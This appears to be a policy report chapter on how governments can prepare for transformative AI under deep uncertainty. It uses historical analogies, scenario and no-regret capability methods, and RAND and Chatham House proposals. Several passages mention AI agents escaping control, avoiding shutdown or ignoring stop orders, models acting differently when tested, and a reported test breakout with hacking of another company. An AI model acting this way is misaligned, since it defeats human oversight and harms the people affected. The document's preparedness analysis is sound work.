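The American company Phillips found the huge Ekofisk field off the Norwegian coast in late 1969. In June 1971 a committee of the Norwegian parliament agreed on ten principles, which Norwegians now call the ten oil commandments. They include national control of all activity on the Norwegian shelf, a state oil company, new industry based on petroleum, and care for nature. Norway set up Statoil, the state company, a year later. It also taxed the oil companies heavily, adding a special tax on their profits in 1975.

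The ten principles settled who would own and control the oil, but not what to do with the money. In a 1974 report to parliament, the finance ministry warned that spending the revenue too fast would drive up wages and damage the rest of Norwegian industry, and it recommended extracting the oil slowly. The government still borrowed heavily against future oil income in the following years. Wages shot up, as the ministry had warned, and in 1978 the government had to freeze wages and prices.

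A Norwegian committee proposed a fund in 1983. The idea gained support after the oil price collapsed in 1986 and caused a budget shortfall, and parliament passed the law in 1990. The government made the first deposit in 1996, when it finally had a surplus. By late 2025 the fund was worth more than 20 trillion kroner, or over 3.5 million kroner for each Norwegian.

Norway puts the state's oil and gas revenue into a fund that invests it abroad, so that the money does not overheat the economy at home. Under a guideline from 2001, the government may on average spend only what the fund is expected to earn after inflation. It originally set this at 4% of the fund's value a year and lowered it to 3% in 2017. With 20 trillion kroner in the fund, that allows 600 billion a year. If share prices fell and the fund lost a fifth of its value, the limit would drop to 480 billion, but the government can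 exceed the limit in a bad year and make up for it later.

Any majority in parliament could abandon the guideline, because it is not a law. It has lasted because the main parties accept it, and perhaps because the fund became large enough for voters to want to protect it. Britain also took a great deal of oil from the North Sea, but it spent the revenue as it came in and has no comparable fund.

Norway controlled its oil from the start, but it took more than 25 years to begin saving and made expensive mistakes in between. It could afford those mistakes because the oil lasted for decades. Its success therefore owes less to early foresight than it may seem.

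### How the four cases compare with AI

| Case | Known date | Agreed threat or opportunity | Clear owner | Cost of being wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum computers | No, so officials set their own | Yes, among experts | Yes | Too early: upgrades sooner than necessary. Too late: exposed secrets |
| Year 2000 | Yes | Yes, though not how serious | Yes, but late | Too much: wasted repairs. Too little: failures in essential services |
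| Automation commission | No | No | Only until it reported | Too much: needless public jobs. Too little: long unemployment |
| Norwegian oil | No, but revenue built up slowly | Yes | Yes | Too much spending: a damaged economy. Too little: slower gains for citizens |
| Transformative AI | No | No | Rarely | Differs for each contingency |

Only the year 2000 problem had a date that nobody could dispute, and even then most of the work happened in the last few years. The lack of a date for AI therefore makes planning harder, but the quantum case suggests that officials can set a deadline for their own preparations without predicting when the technology will arrive. A government could decide, for example, that by the end of 2027 a named agency must have the power to disconnect an AI system from a data centre and have practised doing it.

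Mosca's reasoning also applies to AI, with some changes. If a government needs four years to pass a law and build a system for supporting people who lose their jobs to AI, and large job losses could start in three, it is already a year late. This calculation leaves out x, the time that data must stay secret. A similar term is needed when a decision is hard to reverse, such as publishing a powerful model for download, because the government then has to consider what people could do with the model over the following years.

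Agreement on the threat is harder to reproduce for AI. Anyone who doubted the year 2000 problem could set a clock forward and watch the program fail, and Shor's result is a mathematical proof. The evidence about AI and jobs looks much more like what the automation commission had: a real increase in technological progress, some worrying figures for particular groups, and respected economists on both sides. The commission was right to be calm in 1966, but that does not show that calm is justified in 2026. Its members were judging machines that took over particular tasks and left people plenty of others to move to, whereas AGI would leave far fewer.

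Putting someone clearly in charge seems to matter more than forecasting well. The automation commission had the best analysis of the four and the least effect, while Koskinen's council started late with a crude list of faults and got the work done. The American quantum order sensibly requires each agency to provide a contact's name and details within a month. Most governments could do the same for AI emergencies this winter at almost no cost, and it would be more useful than publishing another set of principles.

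The case for acting early is strong for quantum computing, because a government that acts late loses secrets it can never recover. It is similar for loss of control, where an inexpensive exercise could prevent an irreversible accident. The case is less clear for job losses. A permanent programme of public jobs would be an expensive mistake if existing jobs did not disappear, so it is better to tie its start to a trigger than to a fixed date.

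Norway is the best guide to the success scenario, but mainly for countries that already own something valuable. AI profits are harder to tax than Norway's oil because a company can move profits to a tax haven but cannot move an oil field. South Korea's chip factories put it closer to Norway's position than Britain or India is, but its boom could end within a few years, so it may not get the quarter-century Norway had to correct its mistakes.

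None of the four cases closely matches an AI system that escapes human control. In the quantum and year 2000 cases, engineers knew how to fix the problem, and governments mainly had to make sure that everyone did the work in time. No such fix is known yet for AI, as Britain's AI Security Institute has warned. A deadline and a responsible official would still help a government contain an accident, but not fix its cause. Unlike a faulty date field, an AI agent that is trying to avoid shutdown may also move while engineers look for it.

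## How can a government plan without knowing which future is likely?

A government that doesn't know which future is likely can choose measures that would work tolerably well in many possible futures, agree on the signs to watch for, and change the plan when those signs appear. Dutch officials plan flood defences this way. In August 2026, Mengesha and colleagues tried a similar method on AI emergencies. Their trial was small, but the ability to coordinate a response ranked near the top for almost every goal they assumed a government might have.

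The approach suits what researchers call deep uncertainty, in which experts cannot agree on the probabilities or even on the range of outcomes. Nobody has records for AGI like the decades of fire records that let an insurer set prices without knowing which houses will burn.

### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND set out one of the best-known methods, robust decision making, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts start with a plan that somebody already favours, whereas planners usually start with a forecast and look for the best response to it. The analysts use a computer to test the plan in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, look for what the failures have in common, change the plan to deal with them, and test it again. If they use probabilities at all, they do so at the end, to show how likely the bad futures would have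 to be to justify a more cautious plan.

Lempert and David Groves later used the method with a water agency east of Los Angeles. The agency's plan mostly failed when three things happened together: less rain fell, less of it soaked into the ground, and climate change cut imported supplies more than expected. Officials could use this finding without agreeing on how likely that combination was, because it showed them what to monitor.

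A common way to compare plans is by their regret, which is how much worse a plan turns out than the best available plan for the same future. Suppose Valdia's finance ministry is considering three ways to prepare for AI job losses and estimates the total cost of each in billions, including the harm to people who get no help. The figures are invented.

| Plan | No large losses | Slow losses | Fast losses | Largest regret |
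|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait and see | 0 | 10 | 40 | 25 |
| Permanent public jobs | 12 | 12 | 15 | 12 |
| Public jobs that start at a trigger | 1 | 6 | 18 | 3 |

If losses come fast, for example, waiting costs 40 billion and permanent public jobs cost 15 billion, so the regret from waiting is 25 billion. The plan with a trigger is the cheapest in only one of the three futures, but in the other two it costs at most 3 billion more than the cheapest plan.

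Leaving aside the slow case, the trigger costs less on average than waiting if the chance of fast losses is above 1 in 23, or about 4%, and less than permanent jobs if it is below 79%. An official who puts the chance at 10% and another who puts it at 60% can therefore both support the trigger.

The answer depends on which plans and futures the ministry put in the table, and on its cost estimates. A robust plan is also a compromise, and someone who knew the future could choose a better one. But the column for "no large losses" is a useful check on excessive caution. Sarma and colleagues warn that people can defend almost any spending on safety by pointing to a possible catastrophe. The column shows how an expensive precaution would compare with the other plans if no catastrophe happened.

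### How the Dutch plan for a rising sea

About a quarter of the Netherlands lies below sea level, and a storm in 1953 killed more than 1,800 people there. Engineers cannot predict how fast the sea will rise this century, since that depends on future emissions and on how much ice the polar ice sheets lose. If they build for the worst case now, they may waste billions, but large flood barriers take decades to plan and build.

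Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues described a way to plan without knowing which future is likely in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013). For each measure, planners work out the conditions under which it would stop being good enough. They then map which measures could replace it at that point and which ones an earlier choice would have ruled out. The result resembles a metro map, on which a government can change lines only at certain stations.

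Take an invented barrier that works until the sea has risen 60 centimetres and takes 25 years to replace.

| Speed of sea-level rise | Barrier fails in | Latest start on a replacement | Rise by that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 mm a year | Year 100 | Year 75 | 45 cm |
| 10 mm a year | Year 60 | Year 35 | 35 cm |
| 15 mm a year | Year 40 | Year 15 | 22.5 cm |

Officials don't have to choose a row today, but they do have to track how fast the sea is rising as well as how far it has risen. If they waited for a rise of 45 centimetres before starting, and the sea rose by 15 millimetres a year, they would start in year 30, which is 15 years too late.

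The Dutch have made decisions this way. In 2008 a government commission recommended letting the IJsselmeer, a large lake behind a sea dam, rise by up to 1.5 metres so that it could keep draining into a higher sea. The government later chose to install pumps and hold the lake's winter level until at least 2050, with a smaller rise possible afterwards. This avoids rebuilding harbours and dikes around the lake for a rise that might not be necessary, and leaves time to change the plan.

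A 2012 law also put a commissioner in charge of Dutch planning, who proposes a programme every year, and created a fund to pay for it. Officials review the main decisions every six years. Without these arrangements, a plan to adapt later could easily become an excuse for doing nothing.

AI is harder to monitor than sea level, which rises slowly, can be measured by anyone and does not react to being measured. AI capability can jump between two assessments, companies hold much of the evidence, and some models behave differently when they are being tested. As with encryption, a government could still estimate how long its preparations would take and choose a warning sign that would appear early enough to complete them. For fast-moving dangers there may be no such sign, in which case the sensible course is to start preparing now.

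### Mengesha and colleagues' method for AI emergencies

The British office's scenarios describe whole futures. Mengesha and colleagues wanted to know more specifically what a government would need to be able to do in a crisis. They chose four kinds of threat and asked three yes-or-no questions about each.

| Threat | Questions used to vary the scenarios |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | Do only a few actors have the capability? Is the harm tangible? Has AI recursively improved itself? |
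| Concentration of power | Does somebody intend the outcome? Is the actor authorised to use AI for this purpose? Does the AI act without human approval? |
| Biological attack | Does somebody intend it? Is the actor authorised? Do only a few actors have the capability? |
| Cyber attack | Does somebody intend it? Do only a few actors have the capability? Does the AI act without human approval? |

Three yes-or-no questions have eight possible sets of answers, so the four threats should give 32 scenarios. The paper uses fewer, 28 in one place and 29 in another, presumably because some combinations had no good example. The team picked scenarios that were as different as possible, regardless of likelihood. If several fitted the same combination, it chose the most severe.

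Next, the team listed 65 government capabilities, each written as a function and a target. For example, the function "contain" and the target "deployment" together describe the capability to contain an AI system that is already in use. This is more precise than "respond to AI incidents", which could cover many different actions.

Raters then consider each capability in each scenario. They begin with three yes-or-no tests, which the paper calls gates:

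- **Applicable:** does the scenario create a need for the capability?
- **Deployable:** could a competent government improvise it in time?
- **Necessary:** would the response fail without it because nothing else could do the job?

They also give two scores from 1 to 3. For effectiveness, 1 means the capability makes no noticeable difference and 3 means it changes the course of the crisis. For side effects, 1 means it requires only money and effort, and 3 means it does harm that lasts for years or falls on people who were in little danger. The scenario itself has a separate severity score: 1 for a national crisis, 2 for a global catastrophe and 3 for a threat to humanity's survival.

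These scores depend on timing. Containing an escaped agent might mean disconnecting one customer in the first hour but thousands a week later. Raters therefore score a capability at the earliest moment when the need exists, a well-meaning government would know about it and agree to act, and the action could still reach its target.

### The no-regret rule, worked through

The team's main rule for setting priorities, which it calls the no-regret rule, is to count the scenarios in which a capability applies, scores at least 2 for effectiveness and scores at most 2 for side effects. In the invented example below, each cell shows the effectiveness score followed by the side-effects score. A dash means the capability does not apply.

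| Capability | Escaped agent | Engineered virus | Attack on power grid | Officials use AI to seize power | No-regret count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a named agency in charge | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 1, 1 | 3 |
| Disconnect AI from data centres | 3, 2 | – | 3, 2 | 1, 2 | 2 |
| Shut down the national internet | 3, 3 | – | 2, 3 | 1, 3 | 0 |

Naming an agency ranks first because it helps in three scenarios and harms nobody. Shutting down the internet would stop the escaped AI agent, but its side effects rule it out in every scenario. None of the measures works in the scenario in the last column, because the officials who would order them are the problem.

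A government might care more about capabilities that can end a crisis by themselves. It would then count only the cells rated 3 for effectiveness and at most 2 for side effects. Disconnection would keep its score of 2, and the score for naming an agency would fall to zero. The ratings stay the same, so ministers can argue about their goals without repeating the technical work.

The name "no-regret" slightly overstates what the rule guarantees. A side-effects score of 2 can still mean significant harm, and spending alone scores 1, whether it is for a phone list or a billion-pound laboratory. The treasury would have to compare prices separately. The rule also leaves out the deployable test, which matters at the next step because the government has to build a useful capability beforehand if nobody could improvise it.

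### Results of the pilot

The team's ratings cover only 13 of the 65 capabilities, because rating all of them in 28 scenarios would require several judgements for each of 1,820 pairs. The team also tried using language models as raters, but says someone would first need to check the models' ratings against those of human experts.

Two forms of coordination, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, came top under nearly every rule. The exception was the rule that counts only decisive capabilities. Under that rule, containing deployed AI led, qualifying in 32% of scenarios, while mobilising institutions qualified in just 4%. The invented table shows the same reversal.

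The finding about coordination is plausible, but the method may favour it. When raters assess a capability, they assume that everything it depends on is missing and that everything it hands over to is in place. Someone rating a lead agency would therefore assume that the teams it directs can do their jobs, but in a real crisis the agency might take charge promptly and find that no one can disconnect anything.

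For loss of control, the gap between the capabilities that scenarios required and those that a competent government could assemble in time was 62%, compared with 36% for cyber attacks. Some of these scenarios required 12 capabilities at once. If a government had an independent 90% chance of having each one working, it would have all 12 about 28% of the time.

Preparing for scenarios that threaten human survival added only four capabilities to the list: containment of computing power, models, deployed systems and infrastructure. This might reassure a minister who fears that planning for extinction would have no limit, though the list could grow because 52 capabilities are unrated.

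The team recommends two inexpensive steps for governments: naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis, and checking whether it has working contacts with AI developers, suppliers and regulators in allied countries. Both would be worth doing even if the pilot's numbers were wrong. But the method covers only what a government should be able to do, and leaves out the trigger. It also assumes a generally competent government, so each country would have to audit its own capabilities.

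### When most of the scenarios are about terrorism

The choice of scenarios can distort a whole plan. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security wrote 15 National Planning Scenarios and used them to work out what police, hospitals and other services should be able to do. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Preparedness System*, the resulting Target Capabilities List identified 36 areas. Twelve of the scenarios were about terrorism, and the other three were an influenza pandemic, an earthquake and a hurricane. Mengesha and colleagues argue that this emphasis on terrorism skewed the list.

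The distortion was probably smaller than one would expect from the figure of twelve out of fifteen. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found in *Homeland Security* (2005) that most of the capabilities on the list apply to all emergencies, though preventing terrorist attacks takes special ones. A field hospital, for example, is as useful after an earthquake as after a bomb. Federal money for local emergency services also emphasised terrorism, but GAO noted that those services could use it for other hazards.

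Seven weeks after that report, Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans. The government had a hurricane among its scenarios and still responded badly, so the mix of scenarios was not the only problem. Three years later, the department still had not finished a process for measuring the country's preparedness against the list or an inventory of what federal agencies could do (GAO's *Emergency Management*). The list was of limited use while the government didn't know which of those capabilities it already had.

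Mengesha and colleagues add that scenarios from the mid-2000s kept shaping the list long after the threats had changed. Officials eventually replaced it with a set of "core capabilities". FEMA, the federal emergency agency, describes 32 of them in its *Core Capability Development Sheets* (2020). But the *Crosswalk of Target Capabilities to Core Capabilities* matches all 37 items on the 2007 version of the old list to new ones, if awkwardly in a few cases, so much of the old list probably survived under other names.

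Their own scenarios have a gap of this kind. None of the four threats is mass unemployment, so a government that used only these scenarios would see no reason to prepare to register a million people for benefits. The omission is reasonable for a study of sudden crises, but a finance ministry would have to add its own scenarios.

### Keeping options open

RAND researchers propose in *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage on an Uncertain Path to Superintelligence* that the United States organise its whole AI strategy around uncertainty, an approach they call "Freedom of Action". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised the paper in his newsletter (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*).

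The paper compares seven strategies the country might eventually need. They include dominating AI development, building superintelligence jointly with other countries including China, agreeing on a verifiable worldwide halt, and relying on markets to make AI safe. The bleakest is to build self-sustaining settlements so that some people survive if everything else fails. Which strategy is best depends on five questions that nobody can yet answer:

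- how close dangerous AI is
- whether people and advanced AI can coexist stably
- whether countries can cooperate to hold back
- whether one country could gain a decisive lead
- whether governments could suppress AI programmes at home or abroad

RAND proposes spending money now on measures that would keep several strategies available, such as better information about who has advanced AI and computing power, technology for checking whether countries keep an agreement, and "break-glass" plans for crises. A year earlier, Mazarr and Agachi compared six strategies and also concluded with a set of no-regret steps.

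Some options close off others. One of the seven strategies includes being ready to destroy foreign AI programmes, and visible preparations for that would make China less likely to join a shared project. The United States therefore can't keep all seven equally open. Verification technology is a better investment than most because it would help with both a halt and joint development. Giving each option an expiry date, as the Dutch do, would also help, because officials could otherwise describe any delay as keeping their options open.

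Clark thinks current American policy is closest to the market strategy, and compares it to upgrading a car's engine without fitting seatbelts or brakes. His own company is one of those developing AI, but the criticism fits the events of June 2026, when the government had to stop a model and had no agreed way to do it.

A narrower RAND proposal, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), addresses the fear that whichever country reaches AGI first will permanently dominate the others. It draws on the Cold War idea that a country whose nuclear forces could survive, or ride out, a surprise attack had less reason to fire first in a panic. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled forces, without trying to win the race to AGI or slow it down.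 The strategy would be useful whether AGI came in 2027 or 2050. However, it is aimed at hostile states and would probably do much less about an AI system that escaped its American developer.

### Agreements drafted before a crisis

Chatham House, a British think tank, recommends that governments draft international agreements before they are ready to sign them. Its example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, in which countries agreed to cut their use of HFCs, refrigerant gases that warm the climate. An American-led draft had been ready for years, so negotiators had a text to work from once the politics changed. They had also talked informally alongside the official meetings, which let countries try out ideas without committing themselves.

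Such a draft treaty needs a settled core, including its scope, main obligations and general approach to compliance. The rest should come in modules so that governments can use the parts that fit the crisis. Existing bodies should be able to enforce the treaty. Some preparation does not need a treaty. For example, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI.

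Chatham House wants governments to have domestic emergency powers that start automatically under conditions set in advance. These powers would let officials demand data quickly, restrict an AI system temporarily and contact other governments. Courts would limit the powers, and the government would have to be open about how it used them. This is close to the contingency plan that most countries lack, though each government would still have to write the conditions.

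The HFC comparison makes AI diplomacy look a little more promising than it is. Countries already had a working treaty to amend, and chemical companies had substitutes to sell. Neither is true of superintelligence. A draft on a smaller matter, such as how quickly one government must tell another about an escaped AI agent, seems more likely to be useful, and the proposed Manchester Compact could include one. Chatham House accepts that governments might still not use a draft when the crisis comes, but writing one takes very little effort.

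### Objections to planning with scenarios

Scenarios reflect the people who write them. Mengesha and colleagues compared their scenarios with the British government's five futures and found that each scenario could happen in at least two of the futures. But only 14% could happen in Slow Burn, the future with the least progress, and most suited Take-Off better. An official who expects Slow Burn could fairly complain that people worried about Take-Off had written the scenarios. The yes-or-no questions make such a bias easier to see, but they don't remove it, because the team also chose the questions.

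One partial remedy is to have other people play through the scenarios. In RAND's "The Day After AGI" exercises, described by Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) in *Infinite Potential*, participants face a crisis that is also a sign of a larger change to come, and advise someone playing the national security adviser. RAND has since held 26 games about severe economic disruption, and Sytsma (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, compiles the capabilities and playbooks that participants thought a government would need. These games cover the economic side that Mengesha and colleagues leave out. Players may notice things the scenario writers missed, but they still start from the writers' story.

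Plans also become outdated, and in AI this can happen within months. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues described AI models as having broad knowledge but limited ability to carry out complex security operations by themselves. That July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked another company. A yearly review would have been too slow, so a plan should also name events that trigger an early review.

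Publishing a plan might signal intentions that a government would rather hide, or doesn't have. If a finance ministry published a detailed response to 15% unemployment, newspapers might report that it expected 15% unemployment. A published plan to disable foreign data centres would be far more dangerous, because a rival might decide to strike first. Mengesha and colleagues reply that their list describes what governments do, not how to attack them, and that an enemy could work out most of the gaps anyway. They also see an advantage in openness, since allies can share scenarios that contain no secret intelligence. The reply is convincing for civil emergencies, where a government can publish who is in charge and which law applies while keeping passwords, locations and military options secret.

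The forecasts behind many scenarios are weak too. Sarma and colleagues point out that nobody can check anyone's record at predicting AGI, because it hasn't happened yet. They cite a study of 95 predictions about AI in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from past failures. Small teams build the most influential forecasting models, and few outsiders have tried to reproduce the results. Forecasts can also change what they predict. Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years, became a target the industry organised itself to meet. A forecast of AGI by 2030 could likewise attract money that brings AGI closer.

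These are good reasons to distrust a predicted date, but on balance they support planning for several futures. Sarma and colleagues conclude that governments should use forecasts to construct scenarios and invest first in what is useful on any timeline, such as technical expertise and the ability to evaluate AI systems. They admit that on the shortest timelines many of these investments would come too late. That risk favours measures a government can finish in weeks, like naming a lead agency, over a new institute that opens in 2029.

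They are more doubtful about "trip wires", thresholds that automatically set off a response, and would rather use thresholds to decide when to reassess a plan. AI systems have already passed professional exams and other milestones that once seemed remarkable, and no single one caused a dramatic change in policy. People argue about what a threshold means once AI has crossed it, and the right response may depend on circumstances that nobody foresaw.

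This advice is sound for drastic measures but too cautious for small ones. If an AI agent ignored an order to stop, a plan could automatically trigger a call to the lead agency's duty officer, a warning to the data centres and a meeting of ministers within hours. A false alarm would do little harm beyond losing some people a night's sleep. A named person, already contacted by then, should still have to decide whether to cut off a data centre that also serves hospitals.
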